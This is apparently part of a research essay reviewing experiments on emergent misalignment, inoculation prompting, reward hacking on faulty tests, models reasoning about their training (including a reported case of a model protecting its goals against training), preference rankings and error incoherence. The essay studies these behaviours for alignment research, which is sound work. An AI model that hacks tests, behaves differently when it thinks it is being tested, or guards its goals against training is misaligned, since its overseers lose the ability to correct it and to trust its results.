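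A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine alone or about everything, and both solutions fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared the two for efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the data with a small change to the weights, and stable if it still fits when something disturbs that change. The general solution did better on both measures, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe it as much easier to achieve in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

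This is the closest anyone has come to measuring compression pressure on a model's motives. Suppose a network has read so much harmful advice that it can already represent it in general, and restricting it to medicine takes 10 more bits. By the volume premise, about a thousand times as many settings of the weights would then implement the general version as the medical one. Wentworth's argument predicts this kind of result, in which training produces a simple, broad disposition rather than one tied to a context.

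But the training data contained no good advice on other subjects, so nothing in them counted against the broad version. The mouse that trained with its cheese always near the corner had the same problem. When the data do separate two contexts, models learn the distinction easily. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 pieces of secure code. A trigger phrase appeared in the prompt for every insecure piece and no secure one. The model gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained the trigger and aligned answers when it didn't. The training data of a general-purpose model separate many contexts in this way, so we may learn little about the finished model from a preference for broad solutions in narrow datasets.

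Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning rate schedule while training one model to give risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fit the training data equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other subjects. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' claim that training tends to reach the broad solution. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because every schedule used the same data, which never rewarded the model for behaving well on other subjects.

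Emergent misalignment is evidence about whether one disposition governs a model's behavior in many contexts, which is part of the question about unity. It doesn't test planning, because a model can answer a question badly without comparing any courses of action. It also doesn't show that the disposition is a goal, because a model that gives bad advice on every subject might be trying to cause harm or might just have picked up a way of talking.

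### A trait that fades with distance

Even the broad version is narrower than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured how far it was from the model's average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, another AI model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

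The models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The original models showed almost no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

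Li and colleagues' distance is a reasonable measure of how similar two contexts are, and a shard's activity should depend on that similarity. The influence fades gradually. Nobody designed the experiment to test shard theory, but the result is some of the best numerical support the theory has in language models.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts. They also chose the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers showed it too. The scores were imprecise, with a correlation of only 0.60 with human judgments. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship in their own models. A model's activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterward.

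Li and colleagues also ran a close variant of the editing test. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. A direction is a particular pattern of change in the network's activity. If so, this direction might work a little like a goal slot, because removing it would fix all the models. Li and colleagues found that the directions were similar across datasets of advice but not between advice and code. They then tried removing directions from a model trained on bad medical advice.

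| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| One from a model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the misalignment, so these models didn't store a bad disposition in one common place. Even the unedited model (first row) gave a misaligned answer only about once in 22 tries.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character has fairly unified values, so on this view behavior should change everywhere at once. Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with models they told to be evil. The evil answers of the instructed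 models had almost no relation to distance on average (a correlation of −0.08), but the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. In the model at −0.66, playing an evil character produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't rule out personas as clearly as Li and colleagues suggest.

All these findings may depend on small details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but most of this effect was due to the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. A disposition that changes so easily doesn't look much like a deeply stored goal, though a goal in a slot that training could easily rewrite might change just as easily.

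### An instruction that changes what training teaches

Adding one sentence to the training examples can determine whether a model learns a trait broadly or only in a particular context. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model showed both traits in ordinary conversations too. In a method they call inoculation prompting, the researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out when they tested the model. The model trained this way answered in English, but still often in capitals.

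The update rule from Turner's maze example suggests why it works. Fine-tuning on examples follows the same rule, with every example treated as a rewarded action. The factor 1 − *p* therefore makes each update small when *p*, the model's probability of giving the answer, is already high. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the factor is 0.05, so each example changes the weights about a twentieth as much. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

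The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned code but not errors had no such effect. The method also worked on models trained only on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which cause emergent misalignment too, though it is unclear why.

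Another experiment showed that the instruction's effect depends on what the model already associates with it. The researchers first taught a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish text in capitals. "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on whether it learned to write in capitals.

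A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in a toy setting that an instruction's effect on the untrained model predicted its effect on training. But a suitable instruction can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often fail to bring out the bad trait, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

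These results limit what one can conclude from the efficiency of general solutions. The broad trait was the smallest change that fit the data until the instruction was added, after which the model needed almost no change because it already spoke Spanish when told to. Training seems to find policies close to the existing network, which need not be the policies with the shortest descriptions. This supports shard theory's emphasis on the path of training.

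After inoculation, Tan and colleagues could still bring the trait back fairly easily with other prompts, so the model had kept it as an influence that only some contexts activate. Their experiments don't show whether such an influence could direct a planner, and they used only fine-tuning on fixed examples. Azarbal describes a related method for reinforcement learning, called recontextualization. Developers generate answers using a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then reinforce those answers as if they had come from a more permissive prompt.

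### Honest answers that taught cheating

The first version of recontextualization made models worse. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat even if training never reinforced a dishonest answer. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one faulty test. One such test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A model can pass a test like this only by writing a special exception for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

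They proceeded in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests at any price, "Otherwise, you won't be rewarded". It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They threw out every hack and kept 146 honest solutions, along with the reasoning the model had written before each one.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, but without the instruction to pass the tests.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking decreased when the researchers left the instruction in place during training. The written reasoning probably caused the increase. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, even though every answer was honest.

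Turner said the result supported the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The training had selected only honest answers, but had also strengthened the model's habit of thinking about how to pass tests. This is a problem for the idea that accurate scoring would lead a model to adopt the goal of doing the task, because the scoring in this experiment was perfect and the model still learned something else.

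Other researchers disputed how much credit the theory deserved. Oliver Daniels replied that people had worried well before 2022 about policies that get high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter separated two claims that Turner's view combines. The first is that training makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning it has written out, and the second is that training strengthens the internal computation that actually produced the answer. Fine-tuning directly trains the model to imitate written reasoning, so the experiment supports the first claim and barely tests the second. Turner's correction in November 2022 had already weakened the second claim.

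Several readers asked for a version trained on the answers alone, to show whether the reasoning was responsible, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. One reader expected that much longer training on honest answers would eventually reduce the hacking, perhaps almost to zero. Running that longer training would be a small test of the delay thesis. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini provide slight evidence for the thesis, because they already hacked often and did so less after training on the same 146 examples. But they still hacked more than they would have if the instruction had been kept during training.

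The experiment shows that a disposition can grow without earning any reward, which counts against the simple view that models adopt as a goal whatever training selects for. It doesn't show what goal the trained model has. A model that thinks more about tests might be aiming at a high score, or it might mention tests out of habit, with those mentions influencing its answer.

### Models that reason about their training

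Turner's original argument had a gap concerning pretrained models. Some of these models now think about reward a good deal, as their written reasoning shows. OpenAI found that one model, by the end of capabilities-focused training, reasoned elaborately about how its developers might be testing or scoring it. It was sometimes hard to tell even whether the model believed it was in training.

Such a model can also be wrong about what earns reward. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly recognizes a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that following instructions is the rewarded behavior. Mistakes like this could reveal a lot about what a model is aiming at. A model that has only learned to refuse will refuse whatever it believes about the scoring. If a model complies because it believes compliance is rewarded, it is aiming at reward, or at something close to it.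 Researchers could change such beliefs deliberately and see whether the behavior follows, much as the rat experiments changed the value of the food. Thoughts about reward are much weaker evidence on their own, because a model can mention reward without acting on it.

Beren Millidge argues most directly for the view opposite to Turner's. Millidge's *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats the reward as the combined output of everything that scores a model, including any system that monitors its reasoning, and argues that the policy maximizes this reward because training makes it do so. On this view, adding a monitor only produces a new reward with new flaws. This is a useful warning for developers, because training will push the model toward exploiting any flaw it stumbles on. But the argument describes only the direction in which training pushes a policy, so Turner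 could accept it and still deny that the policy represents reward or wants it.

Some models also reason about what training will do to them. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites similar evidence and adds that models sometimes describe later versions as their future selves.

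A model that reasons this way needs some planning and at least one goal other than immediate reward, as did Turner's trash-collecting robot, which avoided the reward button to keep its present goals. But this reasoning appeared only occasionally, which fits a context-bound influence better than a goal that all of the model's thinking serves.

The behavioral selection model, which researchers proposed in December 2025, compares such motives by whether they would lead to behavior that training reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, emphasizes that different motives can produce very similar behavior in training but radically different results after release. An AI that wants reward, one that wants to do its task and one that wants to survive training unchanged could all earn the same score. The essay also acknowledges that the model omits how an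 AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, although several arguments for the delay thesis depend on that process.

### One ranking or several

If a model's dispositions formed a single goal, its choices should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

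P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a utility of 1, *y* has a utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models fit this description better. Their preferences rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with 25% if the answers were random. The researchers could also recover the utilities from a network's internal activity using simple probes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

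Later work confirmed the ranking but questioned its influence on behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven newer models, but the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and what models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain outcomes and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

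The ranking also depends on the deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes in several contexts, and 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of them. The rates at which models traded one good against another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of that size would change the ratio to about 25 to one, or four to one.

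Shard theory predicts this dependence on context. However, the changes in rank can be small, and a ranking of 50 outcomes has many places where it could change. A single goal could also produce different answers in different settings. For example, a model whose goal is to say what suits the occasion would have one compact rule but no fixed ranking of outcomes.

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o, when choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Larger models fit this pattern better than smaller ones did. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's choice as time passes. Suppose a sum is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so the agent would rather have $1,000 now. If both payments are two years further away, the $1,000 is worth $294 and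 the $1,500 is worth $375, so the agent would rather wait for the larger sum. Two years later, it would prefer the $1,000 again. Preferences can therefore become more orderly at any one moment without adding up to one goal that an agent pursues consistently over time.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model further to match its preferences to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. The result shows that developers can change a model's preferences broadly, but it isn't evidence that the preferences were stored in a separate part of the network, because training can change any part. An orderly ranking of preferences isn't evidence of this either, since Brown and Young's maze agents had one that a sum of separate attractions could explain.

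### Failures that follow no pattern

A goal that governs a whole system should make its failures consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts. Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The researchers call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

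error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer, since longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent ones on the hardest.

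Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would count against the delay thesis, but their measure doesn't quite support it. In the programming tasks, a model scores 1 for each test its code passes and 0 for each it fails. Three hypothetical programmers, each with 100 tests to pass, illustrate what the measure detects.

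| Programmer | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bad habit and always fails the same ten tests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Is careless and fails each test a tenth of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Sabotages ten tests at random for a rival company | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Error-incoherence measures whether failures repeat, which is only loosely related to whether one goal produced them. The saboteur has a clear goal but is as "incoherent" as the careless programmer, while the programmer with a bad habit is perfectly coherent and needn't have any unwanted goal.

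Critics of the paper made related objections. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models would fit the results equally well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing.

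The paper also argues that optimizers are very unusual. Of all the ways a system's state could change over time, only a tiny fraction steadily pursue one fixed objective, so the researchers don't expect training to produce an optimizer without considerable effort. Belrose and Pope reply to counting arguments by pointing out that networks do learn to add, and that reply applies here too.

One of the experiments does separate a goal from the ability to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. If that holds for general-purpose models, scattered failures on long tasks may come from unreliable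 planning toward a fairly stable goal. But these networks copied an existing optimizer for one kind of objective, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would develop such a goal by itself or store it where anyone could change it.
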